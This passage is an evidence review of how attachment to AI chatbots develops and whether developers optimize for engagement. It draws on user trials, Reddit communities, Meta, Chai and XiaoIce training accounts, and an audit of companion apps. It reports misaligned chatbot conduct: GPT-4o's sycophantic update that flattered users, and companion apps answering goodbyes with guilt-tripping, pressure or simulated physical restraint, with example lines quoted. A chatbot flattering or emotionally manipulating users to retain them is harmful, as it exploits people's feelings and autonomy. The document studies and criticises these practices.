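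Attachment followed a different pattern with Mitsuku, an older chatbot that answered mostly from hand-written rules. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2021 study in which Croes and Antheunis asked 118 people to have seven five-minute conversations with it over three weeks. Participants grew less drawn to Mitsuku and told it less about themselves over time, and they didn't come to see it as a friend.

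In a more recent study that Guingrich and Graziano also describe, Chandra and colleagues (2025) encouraged 89 people to talk about personal matters every day for five weeks with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi. Participants' attachment rose, but their dependence didn't. The two studies differ in many ways, so the comparison is loose, but the most obvious change between 2021 and 2025 is that chatbots became much better at conversation. That alone could explain why the curve fell in the earlier study and rose in this one.

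### A few hours of conversation

The daily conversations in Kirk and colleagues' trial added up to less than four hours per person over the month, while Jeffrey Hall estimated that a casual friendship takes about 50 hours to form. If bonds with chatbots take a similar amount of time, trials of this length cover only the beginning, and we can't tell from their curves whether attachment later levels off, speeds up or fades.

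Assigned use also makes engagement optimization harder to detect, because an optimizer works largely by getting people to talk more often and for longer, and a daily quota prevents most of that. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour with bonuses, and 91% of those who started reached the final session. The dropout rate didn't differ between the settings. Without pay, users who found the coldest version dull might have left in the first week, while some users of the warmer versions might have talked for hours. The researchers asked participants each week about their willingness to continue, but left those results for a separate paper.

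Nearly all the evidence on attachment in these trials is self-reported. Kirk and colleagues added one behavioural test, telling people at the end that the servers would shut down and letting them choose whether to say goodbye to their AI. Because the wage was fixed, a goodbye took up time without earning anything. Even so, 44% chose to say goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as among people who had met the AI only once. (The researchers hadn't assigned people to the two studies at random, so other differences may have contributed.)

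People said goodbye most often to a moderately warm AI, but those with the coldest version also said it so often that the average difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI wasn't significant. About 16% of people with the coldest version felt more negative about it after the goodbye, compared with 2 to 3.5% at the other settings. They may have been hoping for some warmth at the end.

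Studies that follow people for longer lose most of their participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 active users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to AI characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots altogether. The researchers counted the 108 as having zero use and statistically corrected for the people who never replied. An analysis of only the 331 who were still using chatbots would have covered 28% of the original group.

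## Surveys, interviews and records of long-term users

A four-week trial is too short to follow a bond like Vera's, which took about two years to form. Researchers mostly study such bonds by interviewing people who already have them or reading what those people post online.

### Early interviews with Replika users

*My Chatbot Companion* (Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 18 people who had become friends with the chatbot Replika. Marita Skjuve conducted the long interviews by telephone, according to SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute where she worked. The relationships typically began out of curiosity and were superficial at first. As users came to trust the chatbot, they told it more about themselves and the relationship became more emotional, much as social penetration theory describes for friendships between people.

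Yet the researchers also list a "rapid onset of affective exploration" among their main findings, meaning that users began exploring feelings with Replika early on. The same person could truthfully say that the friendship deepened over months and that it became personal almost at once.

In a second study, *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 Replika users over 12 weeks. Participants could describe the relationship while it was developing, so they relied less on memory. Their bonds formed gradually and mostly as the theory predicts, although the process differed a good deal between users. Varied conversations helped the relationships develop, and technical problems could set them back.

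Both sets of interviews predate ChatGPT. In them, people bonded gradually with an app that its developer sold as a companion. This is evidence against the idea that a bond that forms slowly is one that nobody tried to create.

### Relationships that started as work

The best evidence that gradual bonds can also form without a companion product comes from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, the Reddit community that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied. It had more than 27,000 members, and the posts in the study date from December 2024 to August 2025. About 37% of the posts mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, compared with 3.5% for Claude, 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. (Replika's users have a Reddit community of their own, which probably explains part of the gap.)

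Only one post in six told readers how the relationship began:

| How the relationship began | Share of all 1,506 posts |
|---|---|
| Unplanned, through practical use | 6.6% |
| Unplanned, through entertainment | 1.8% |
| Unplanned, through curiosity | 1.5% |
| Unplanned, other | 0.3% |
| Planned, to find a relationship | 2.3% |
| Planned, to relieve loneliness | 1.2% |
| Planned, for therapeutic support | 1.1% |
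| Planned, other | 1.9% |
| Not stated | 83.3% |

The paper's overview links all the unplanned beginnings to practical use, but in the breakdown practical use accounts for 6.6% of posts, or about 100. About 35 posts came from people who had set out to find a relationship. These figures count posts, not people, and when the researchers repeated the labelling with a second language model, its labels agreed only moderately with the first model's.

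Many members describe a slow start. One wrote of a companion called Mac that "our connection developed slowly, over time, through mutual care, trust, and reflection", after months of creative projects and problem-solving. Such stories also help members answer the ridicule they often face. Pataranutaporn and colleagues observe that introductions to the group follow a script in which people stress that they never went looking for an AI partner, so someone who had gone looking might well leave that out.

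Forums are also a less direct record of relationships than they seem. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used language models to sort 5,504 posts from eight companion communities. Only 45% of the posts were about the writer's own relationship with a bot, even though the search terms favoured words about relationships and attachment.

Still, the basic finding is believable and fits other research. *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025) drew on a survey of about 200 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviews with 30. Users of both products moved between companionship and practical help, even though their makers market ChatGPT for work and Replika for companionship.

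Most attachments to chatbots can begin unplanned even if people who come for practical reasons are much less likely to form one. Suppose 990,000 people open a chatbot for practical reasons and one in 1,000 becomes attached, while 10,000 open it to find a companion and 6% become attached (all invented figures). That makes 990 unplanned bonds and 600 planned ones, so 62% are unplanned, close to the 61% among Reddit posts that described a beginning. In this example, the people looking for a companion are 60 times as likely to become attached.

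### The user's share of the work

Long-term users often work hard to shape the chatbot. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI advised others to correct it constantly: "When it drifts, say so. When it lands, affirm it." Others had the AI describe its own style, saved the description and pasted it back in whenever the personality changed. One made a list of random settings for the companion, including mood, hunger and how well it had slept, so that it would not always be the same.

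These users in effect optimize the chatbot themselves by keeping the replies they like and discarding the rest, so after six months it suits them much better than it did on the first day. Attachment could grow slowly for that reason alone, even if the developer did nothing to encourage it. It could also grow because people value what they have built.

Another member proposed on one knee, and the chatbot replied that a relationship between a human and an AI could never work. The member kept courting the chatbot until "she relented". A critic might say the chatbot was designed to resist at first to keep the member interested, but it is at least as plausible that the developer had trained it to discourage romance and that the training failed when the member persisted. The courtship would have been slow and effortful in both cases.

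### What users can't see

None of this clears the developers of general-purpose chatbots, who may still have trained them for engagement or for user approval.

One company might train its chatbot on users' ratings, and another on whether users return the next day. Both chatbots could learn to offer two kind sentences before correcting a cover letter when the user mentions a string of rejections. The user would get the same reply from both and couldn't tell from it which one was trained on return visits.

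The fact that a relationship began with a practical task is also weak evidence about whether the AI is optimizing for engagement. Most people presumably open a general-purpose assistant for practical reasons, whatever its developer is aiming for. Once an outsider knows that someone's partner is ChatGPT, learning that the relationship began with work on a spreadsheet gives a likelihood ratio close to 1.

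Users can notice when a chatbot changes. About 2% of the posts raised concerns about emotional manipulation by companies, and one writer described a sudden push towards flirting and sex "that wasn't there before". An abrupt change is more informative than a slow growth curve because the user's habits are unlikely to have changed overnight. But the change could come from a new training objective, new written instructions or a side effect of an unrelated update.

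Members also wrote about losing GPT-4o, the OpenAI model to which many were attached, when GPT-5 arrived. One called the week without it "crushing". A company intent on keeping these users would probably not have withdrawn the model, which is some evidence against the view that OpenAI deliberately fostered their attachment. But OpenAI brought the model back, and people with AI partners may have been too few to affect the original decision. One member reported applying for a 13-hour work shift to pay for access to it, so attachment can bring in money even if nobody set out to create it.

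### When the average rises and nobody changes

Interviews and forums mostly reach people who kept using the AI. This survivor bias can make attachment appear to grow when it does not.

Suppose 100 people start using a chatbot on the same day, and each person's attachment to it stays constant. Fifty have an attachment of 20 on a 100-point scale, and 20% of those remaining leave each week. The other fifty have an attachment of 60, and 2% of those remaining leave each week.

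| Week | Users at 20 who remain | Users at 60 who remain | Average attachment of those remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 5 | 16 | 45 | 49 |
| 10 | 5 | 41 | 55 |
| 20 | 1 | 33 | 59 |

The average rises quickly and then levels off, the same pattern habit researchers found in individuals. Even if each person's attachment fell by half a point a week, the average among those remaining would still rise from 40 to about 50 over ten weeks.

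A researcher can avoid the mistake by comparing the same people at both dates. The 46 users who remain at week 10 averaged 55 both then and at the start. But the comparison requires a measurement from the first day, and researchers interview people about an AI partner only after the relationship has formed.

Survivor bias also makes engagement optimization harder to detect. Suppose the company finds a way to halve departures among its less attached users, to 10% a week. More of them remain at week 10, so average attachment is then only 48. Better retention therefore flattens the curve, and a steep rise in average attachment could mean that a product is failing to keep most of its users.

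Individual stories have a related problem, because people whose attachment grows may be more likely to stay long enough to be interviewed. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, about 68% of participants had a rising trend in sadness at parting. If half of them were still using a chatbot after a year, but only 5% of everyone else were, then about 96% of those available for interview would have a story of growing attachment. These stories would all be true, but they would be very weak evidence of what usually happens to people who try the product.

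The Reddit posts show signs of this selection. About 30% came from people who had used their AI companion for more than six months, and 5% from new users. In a quarter of the posts, users said they planned to continue the relationship, and in 0.7% they said they planned to cut back or quit. Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may miss people who had a bad experience and left.

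### Character.AI users at one moment

A much larger survey has the same difficulty. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. According to Stanford (2026), they recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Of the participants, 237 also donated chat histories of about 2,000 messages each. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in 2026.

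People who had used chatbots for longer also used them more intensely. Zhang and colleagues call this consistent with a cycle in which use deepens engagement and engagement leads to more use. But they surveyed each person only once, and the same pattern could appear just because less attached users quit. In the example of the 100 users, people who joined ten weeks ago are on average more attached than people who joined today, although no one's attachment has changed.

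It is also unclear whether "intensity" here means use or feeling. The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), lists the seven questions behind the score. One asks how many minutes a day people spend chatting, and another asks whether they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared. A version that separated behaviour from attitudes fitted the data slightly better, but the two parts were so strongly correlated (r = 0.88) that the researchers kept a single score. That score can't show whether attachment grew with use or lagged behind it.

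The survey does show that people's stated purposes poorly predict the relationships they describe. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the relationship. This supports the Reddit finding that bonds often form while people are using chatbots for something else. The gap may also reflect the format of the questions, since the one about purpose allowed a single answer, while the one about the relationship asked for a few keywords and gave "friend" as an example.

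Zhang and colleagues mainly studied well-being. More intense chatbot use went with higher well-being overall, but people who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than others who used them as intensely. The difference was larger among those who used chatbots more or confided in them more. People with fewer close friends and relatives were also more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and the researchers found no sign that this made up for having fewer close relationships.

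This pattern could arise because a developer ignored users' welfare or because unhappy people chose companionship more often. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* describes a 12-month study in four countries that found initial evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots and that doing so may then make them lonelier. The researchers urged caution because the analysis was exploratory.

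*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined users' own accounts with quasi-experiments on social media data, which compare groups that the researchers did not assign at random. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the study covered two years and that emotional reliance seemed to deepen in stages familiar from human relationships. If so, a bond that grows slowly may be harmful without being engineered, so harm and intent need separate evidence.

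### Attachment, addiction or something looser

Every claim about how fast attachment grows depends on what counts as attachment. In a review in Addictive Behaviors Reports, Impram, Szabo and their co-authors doubted that existing studies show true attachment and found no proof of a distinct behavioural addiction. Dolan reports that they argue involvement with social AI covers a wide spectrum and doesn't follow a single path from warm feelings to clinical disorder. In their account, someone who relies on a chatbot for reassurance is addicted only if they also lose control over the habit, neglect other parts of life for it or carry on despite real harm.

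The review is limited because it interprets studies without pooling their results and mixes robots, scripted chatbots and modern language models, though it sorts them by type. The original records of the database search no longer exist, so the team had to recheck its sources, and it calls the resulting set non-exhaustive. These bonds may also still be attachment, even though that hasn't been proven.

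*Human-AI attachment* argues that certain apps, including Replika, do evoke attachment behaviour. According to a Harvard summary of one study, Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone in their lives except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. By contrast, *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) covers a study that found the bond rests more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection.

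How quickly an attachment seems to form can depend on how researchers define it. Suppose a user wants to talk to a chatbot every day by week 2, turns to it for comfort by week 6, and by week 12 feels distress when it is unavailable. By week 40, it gives them the confidence to try new things. A researcher who counts the wish to return would date the attachment to week 2. One who requires all four signs in attachment theory would date it to week 40, and would conclude that there was no attachment if the last sign never appeared. A third, who averaged the four signs into one score, would see a gradual increase over most of a year.

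Better scales could reduce the confusion. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-item scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants. The scale has separate measures for emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. These three could easily grow at different speeds, as liking and wanting did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

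*Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes one definition of emotional dependence that includes spending increasing amounts of time with the system. Researchers who used that definition would find that dependent users' engagement had grown, whatever the developer intended.

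## What developers' own documents show about training and testing

Users can't see whether a developer trained a chatbot on approval, on return visits or on neither, but a few development teams have published what they did. The fullest account is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers the AI characters that people create and chat with on Meta's apps, including Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team defines its goal as "improving user engagement breadth and depth" and writes that it optimized the models "directly for product engagement metrics".

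For these characters, nobody needs a growth curve to find out whether the system optimizes for engagement. The horizon takes more working out.

### Meta's loop, step by step

Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of their model between January 2024 and spring 2025, starting from Llama 3.1. They tested the first seven largely in-house, launched the product in July 2024 and then released eight more. They liken the work to climbing a mountain of unknown shape in small steps, because nobody can calculate in advance which change to a model will make people use it more.

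Each step begins with millions of user conversations. The team removes unsafe material, private details and near-duplicates, then keeps a manageable sample. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% must be opening exchanges because the team considers first impressions critical.

Annotators then read a conversation, or chat with a character themselves, and pick the more engaging of two replies. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.

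From these choices the team trains a reward model. If reply A scores a and reply B scores b, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

so equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means 73%. These preferences were the main source of reward. The team also trained smaller models to predict what real users would do after a reply, and tried five signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs up, a thumbs down and written feedback. It ended up using only the ten-minute signal and the thumbs up, and only to help choose training examples.

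Next, in fine-tuning, models write several candidate replies to each sampled conversation, and the team keeps the best-scoring ones and trains the chat model to imitate them. Then, in reinforcement learning, the chat model writes its own replies to unfinished conversations, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Finally, the team runs a seven-day A/B test, typically sending about 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one. Once the team releases a version, users' conversations with it supply the data for the next round.

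### Breadth and depth

The A/B tests measured two things:

breadth = average share of days on which a user was active, counting everyone in the group

depth = total use, such as messages sent, ÷ number of users who were active at all

Suppose a group has four users. In one week, one is active on all seven days and sends 90 messages, one is active on two days and sends 10, and two are never active. Breadth is 9 active days out of a possible 28, or 32%, and depth is 100 messages divided by two active users, or 50. If a new version leads one of the inactive users to send two messages on a single day, breadth rises to 36% while depth falls to 34. A company that watched only one of these numbers could easily misread the change.

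The eight versions released after the launch did as follows against the version in use at the time:

| Version | Released | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4% (unclear) | +3.5% (unclear) |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% (unclear) |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.1% (unclear) | −2.9% |
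| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4% (unclear) | +5.0% |

"Unclear" means that the 95% confidence interval included zero. Nie and colleagues report that 7 of the 8 versions raised engagement, with maximum gains of 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. They write in their introduction that all seven improved on both measures, but their detailed results show that only six did, and only four had statistically clear gains on both.

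If the gains from the eight changes multiplied together, breadth would have risen by about 21% and depth by about 74% in well under a year. Nobody measured that total, and part of each week's gain may have come from novelty. Nie and colleagues show engagement growing over nine months but say that the models don't account for all of it.

Some of the gain probably came from fixing problems that anyone would want fixed. Earlier versions often answered Hindi speakers in English, got stuck in loops or lectured people. Letting characters make pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%. A user who comes back because the character now speaks their language isn't being exploited, although the change is still engagement optimization.

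On conversations from real users, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the old version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually wide margin, yet depth fell. The team concluded that it had trained too hard on an imperfect score, and afterward aimed to keep this win rate below 65%. It judged a version's success by measured use, although most of the reward came from annotators' preferences.

### From ten minutes to a week

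Meta's training signals cover only the next few minutes. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the final reply in a fixed conversation, so it can't reward a reply for what happens next month. If a character says "sleep well" and the user goes to bed, the ten-minute signal records a failure, even if the user returns at breakfast. The seven-day test would count that return. Neither measure would capture the effect of a character holding back warmth in January to make the user more devoted in June, so a week-long test favours tactics that bring users back quickly over those that build attachment slowly.

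This loop did not select directly for bonds that form over months, but it could still produce them as a by-product. The test groups were random samples of users, presumably including some who had talked to the same character for half a year. A version that these people liked better would score well within seven days. The loop can therefore reward a model for maintaining an existing bond without rewarding it for building one slowly. The share of replies with a positive tone also rose from 47% in the first version to 63% in the eighth. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at parting grew over the month even with models that had not been trained on usage.

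In the rest of Meta's account, the only hint of a longer-term aim is that the team balanced short and long conversations when choosing training data, partly for the sake of "power user retention". Nie and colleagues give no 30-day retention figure. They also report no measure of attachment, dependence or loneliness, so their results can't show how quickly anyone bonded with a character.

### XiaoIce and the two-month friendship

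Microsoft launched the social chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014. According to Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, the main goal was a companion with which users would form "long-term, emotional connections". The team measured success by conversation turns per session and the number of active users. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports an average of 23 turns per session and a longest session in China of 7,151 turns, which lasted more than 29 hours. It presents long sessions as a sign of the chatbot's value in people's daily lives.

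Zhou and colleagues typically averaged turns per session over one to six months, because what lengthens one conversation can discourage later ones. A chatbot can stretch a conversation by repeatedly asking "what do you mean?", but few people want to talk to it again. Completing a task quickly shortens the conversation but leads the user to trust the chatbot. The team accepted shorter sessions to build a stronger bond later.

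Even averaged over months, the number of turns per session only partly measures long-term engagement, because someone who has one session of 23 turns and leaves has the same average as someone who has such a session every night. The team needed the number of active users to detect that difference. The paper sets out the mathematics of a system that maximizes long-run reward, but the team describes its own method as trial and error, so engineers, rather than the system, were probably doing much of the long-term planning.

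Zhou and colleagues illustrate their success with one user's history. In the first session he tried out XiaoIce's functions. Within two weeks he was discussing his hobbies, and by four weeks he treated XiaoIce as a friend and asked about his own life. After seven weeks he talked to it almost every day. Two weeks later, at session 71, it was his preferred choice whenever he needed someone to talk to. He had averaged about one session a day.

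This bond grew gradually out of curiosity about a program's features, much like those in the stories people tell to show that nobody engineered their attachment. The designers published it as proof that their design worked. A single, hand-picked case with no comparison group can't establish that the design set the pace, but it does show that a team optimizing for engagement may want attachment to grow slowly and be proud when it does.

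### Chai's thirty days

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to retain more users. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, a reward model scored them, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. Users supplied the labels for training the reward model for free, by continuing to talk or by pressing a button to ask for a different reply.

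The team gave separate groups of new users different reward models and followed them for 30 days. Compared with having no reward model, the results were:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions Chai tested, the one with the longest conversations had the lowest user retention. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar pattern with Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, where the users with the longest sessions had fewer of them. The Zo finding is only a correlation, whereas Chai ran an experiment, although Chai released its paper with the placeholder "X%" still in place of a few results.

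More important for pace, the retention advantage kept growing through the month, roughly with the logarithm of the number of days. It did so even though the reward models scored one reply at a time and nobody had trained them to predict effects a month ahead. This is good evidence that training on short-term signals can have effects that build slowly, although Chai measured retention rather than attachment.

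Chai did use the month to compare its models, and Irvine and colleagues call day-30 retention a typical target for the industry. In follow-up work, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) describes the decline in a group's use over time with a formula:

engagement on day t = α × t^γ

Here α sets the starting level and γ, which is negative when use declines, sets how fast it fades. With γ at −0.5, use on day 30 is 18% of use on day 1, and with γ at −0.4 it is 26% (both values of γ are invented). A company that compares versions by γ is selecting on the shape of a curve, but the curve tracks use rather than attachment, and for most users it slopes downwards.

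### GPT-4o in April 2025

Companies that make companion products have an obvious interest in engagement. The evidence on general-purpose assistants is more mixed, and most of what is public concerns one update to ChatGPT.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in A/B tests liked it, and the company released it.

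A thumbs up measures approval, so on this account the flattery began as a by-product. However, OpenAI says the A/B tests included "usage patterns" among their measures, which complicates that account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. By that spring, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company.

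If OpenAI chose this version partly because of its return rate, it was to that extent optimizing for engagement by choosing among finished models. The reporting doesn't show that the return rate was decisive, since people also liked the replies. OpenAI then gave up the version, even though it brought users back more often. A company that cared only about use might not have done that, although public ridicule gave OpenAI another reason. It returned to the March version, which chief executive Sam Altman also considered too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. So a chatbot can stay warm because its developer values something else about it.

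Training on approval doesn't always increase use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test in which developers rewarded a chatbot for replies likely to earn a "love" reaction. The most heavily trained version earned 28% more "love" reactions, but it also began to end conversations needlessly, probably because people react warmly to a goodbye. Nie and colleagues noticed that their users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat. An outsider who saw a chatbot end a conversation with a kind farewell might think the developer was trying to limit use, when the farewell actually came from training the chatbot to earn "love" reactions.

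### What companies say they want

OpenAI first explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That August, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said that it wants people to get what they came for and leave, that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a good sign. But it also said that it pays attention to "whether you return daily, weekly, or monthly", as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

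The company's reasoning is partly sensible. People return to a good dentist, and a firm that sells subscriptions needs some way to learn whether its product helps. But return visits can't distinguish usefulness from dependence. Measuring over a longer period discourages flattery that pleases people only briefly, but it can also reward building attachment slowly. The risk of rewarding dependence depends on whether the company measures "long-term satisfaction" by asking people months later if they are glad they used ChatGPT or by counting how many still use it.

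Internal targets can also change faster than public statements. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, after some users complained that the safer GPT-5 was colder, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". The target doesn't show how staff meant to reach it, and users gained through better search or faster answers would count toward it as much as users gained through a warmer personality.

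Microsoft faced a sharper dispute in June 2026 over an internal strategy document for an assistant called Scout. The document described a plan to "make people addicted" before adding more functions, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant*. *Should AI Be Addictive?* (Battelle, 2026) quotes the reply of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that this was "absolutely a non goal". The company's head of communications added that Scout was meant to give people time back. Nadella told staff that he wasn't sure who had written the document, but 404 Media's *Satya Nadella 'Not Sure' Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI* reported that it listed two Microsoft executives as authors, along with an AI writing tool.

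The leaked phrase is evidence of what some managers wanted, or at least of how they talked. Product teams use "addicted" loosely, and the phrase does not describe a reward signal or test. The denial is also some evidence, because a chief executive can stop something from being a goal by telling staff that it is not one. But neither the phrase nor the denial documents how Microsoft trained or selected Scout.

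### How far a document can be trusted

An explicit statement of method is far stronger evidence than any growth curve. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 30% of companies that optimize for engagement publish a paper saying so, and 0.1% of other companies publish something that reads the same way. The likelihood ratio would be 300, enough to raise a 50% suspicion to 99.7%. The pattern of rising wanting and falling liking in the trial by Kirk and colleagues gave a ratio of only 1.2, as evidence of warmth rather than engagement optimization. A document can also state the time horizon of the optimization, which even a complete record of one user's feelings would not show.

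| Product | Shortest signal described | Longest period for judging versions |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI characters | a reply within ten minutes | 7 days |
| Chai | the user's next message | 30 days |
| XiaoIce | turns in one session | 1 to 6 months |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | thumbs up or down on one reply | not stated; staff describe daily return |

None of these periods comes near the two years of Vera's relationship.

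Finding no such paper is much weaker evidence than finding one. With the same invented figures, 70% of optimizing companies and 99.9% of the others publish no such paper. Its absence therefore gives a ratio of 0.7, which lowers a 50% probability that a company is optimizing only to 41%. Companies also choose what to publish, and a team that writes a paper usually has a success to report and may leave out embarrassing experiments. Nie and colleagues note that the methods behind Character.AI and Replika remain opaque, although these are among the products people most often discuss in connection with attachment.

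Papers also go out of date. Meta's paper appeared in March 2026, almost a year after the last version it covers, and the team could have lengthened its tests or changed its rewards since then. A description of XiaoIce from 2018 doesn't show how Microsoft's assistants work today.

Informal use of a metric is the hardest to document, such as when managers look at return rates while choosing between two candidate models. The New York Times learned from employees about this kind of use in the GPT-4o decision. Without people willing to talk, investigators would need legal powers to demand the records.

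Vera's Theodore runs on Claude, and none of these documents describes how Anthropic trains or selects its models. At most, they affect how likely an outsider should think it is, before looking at Vera's case, that Claude was optimized for engagement. At least three developers of social chatbots have openly optimized for engagement, so the suspicion is plausible, but how much their practice should count against a general-purpose assistant from another company is a matter of judgement.

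## Audits of companion apps in use

Outsiders can test how a chatbot behaves even when the company publishes nothing about how it trained it. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp, tested how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), they found that 11% to 20% of users, depending on the data set, explicitly said goodbye before leaving. After longer conversations, more than half did so on some apps. Unlike closing a web page, saying goodbye gives the company a chance to respond before the user leaves.

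### Twelve hundred goodbyes

The team tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then send a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They recorded the companion's reply. They did this 200 times for each app, using new accounts or fresh conversations so that earlier chats couldn't affect the result. Two of the researchers then read the replies, drew up six categories of manipulation and labelled each reply, with very high agreement.

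| Tactic | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing the user to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Hinting that the user will miss something | an offer to show a selfie | 16% |
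| Restraining the user | the character grabs the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | the character carries on talking | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, gave none. Unlike the other five, it sold no premium extras at the time.

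Accounts of the study give different overall figures. The researchers' 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies) covers the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish lowers the share to 31%. The Gazette's "more than 37 percent" and the "over one-third" in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) both refer to the 37.4%. The researchers also wrote "nearly half" at one point, which doesn't match their counts. Only the companions' side of the conversations was real, although the researchers described the farewells as real.

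### What happens when a companion objects

To find out whether such replies keep people talking, the team built a companion called Jessie on GPT-4 and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each person then picked one of three farewells. The researchers randomly assigned Jessie's reply, which was either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. They left out the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes, and they didn't know that they would earn a little extra for staying.

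In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary companion app that ended in one of these ways. They rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Inclination to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
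| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Neediness | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. News reports often repeat the finding that engagement rose up to 14-fold. That figure comes from the hint, which produced an average of 3.37 extra messages, compared with 0.23 for the neutral reply. The multiple is large because the neutral average is very small, and the hint kept people for only about 80 seconds more.

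Participants also rated how they had felt after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five replies, but not the extra time, so angry people seem to have written something short and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect. People gave these ratings after the extra chat, which may partly have shaped them, but what they wrote in the chat is consistent with the ratings. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, all of which a company that counted messages would have recorded as engagement. About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving, 43% were being polite and 15% objected.

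In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. An app could therefore use such hints to increase usage from the first session, before users have grown attached.

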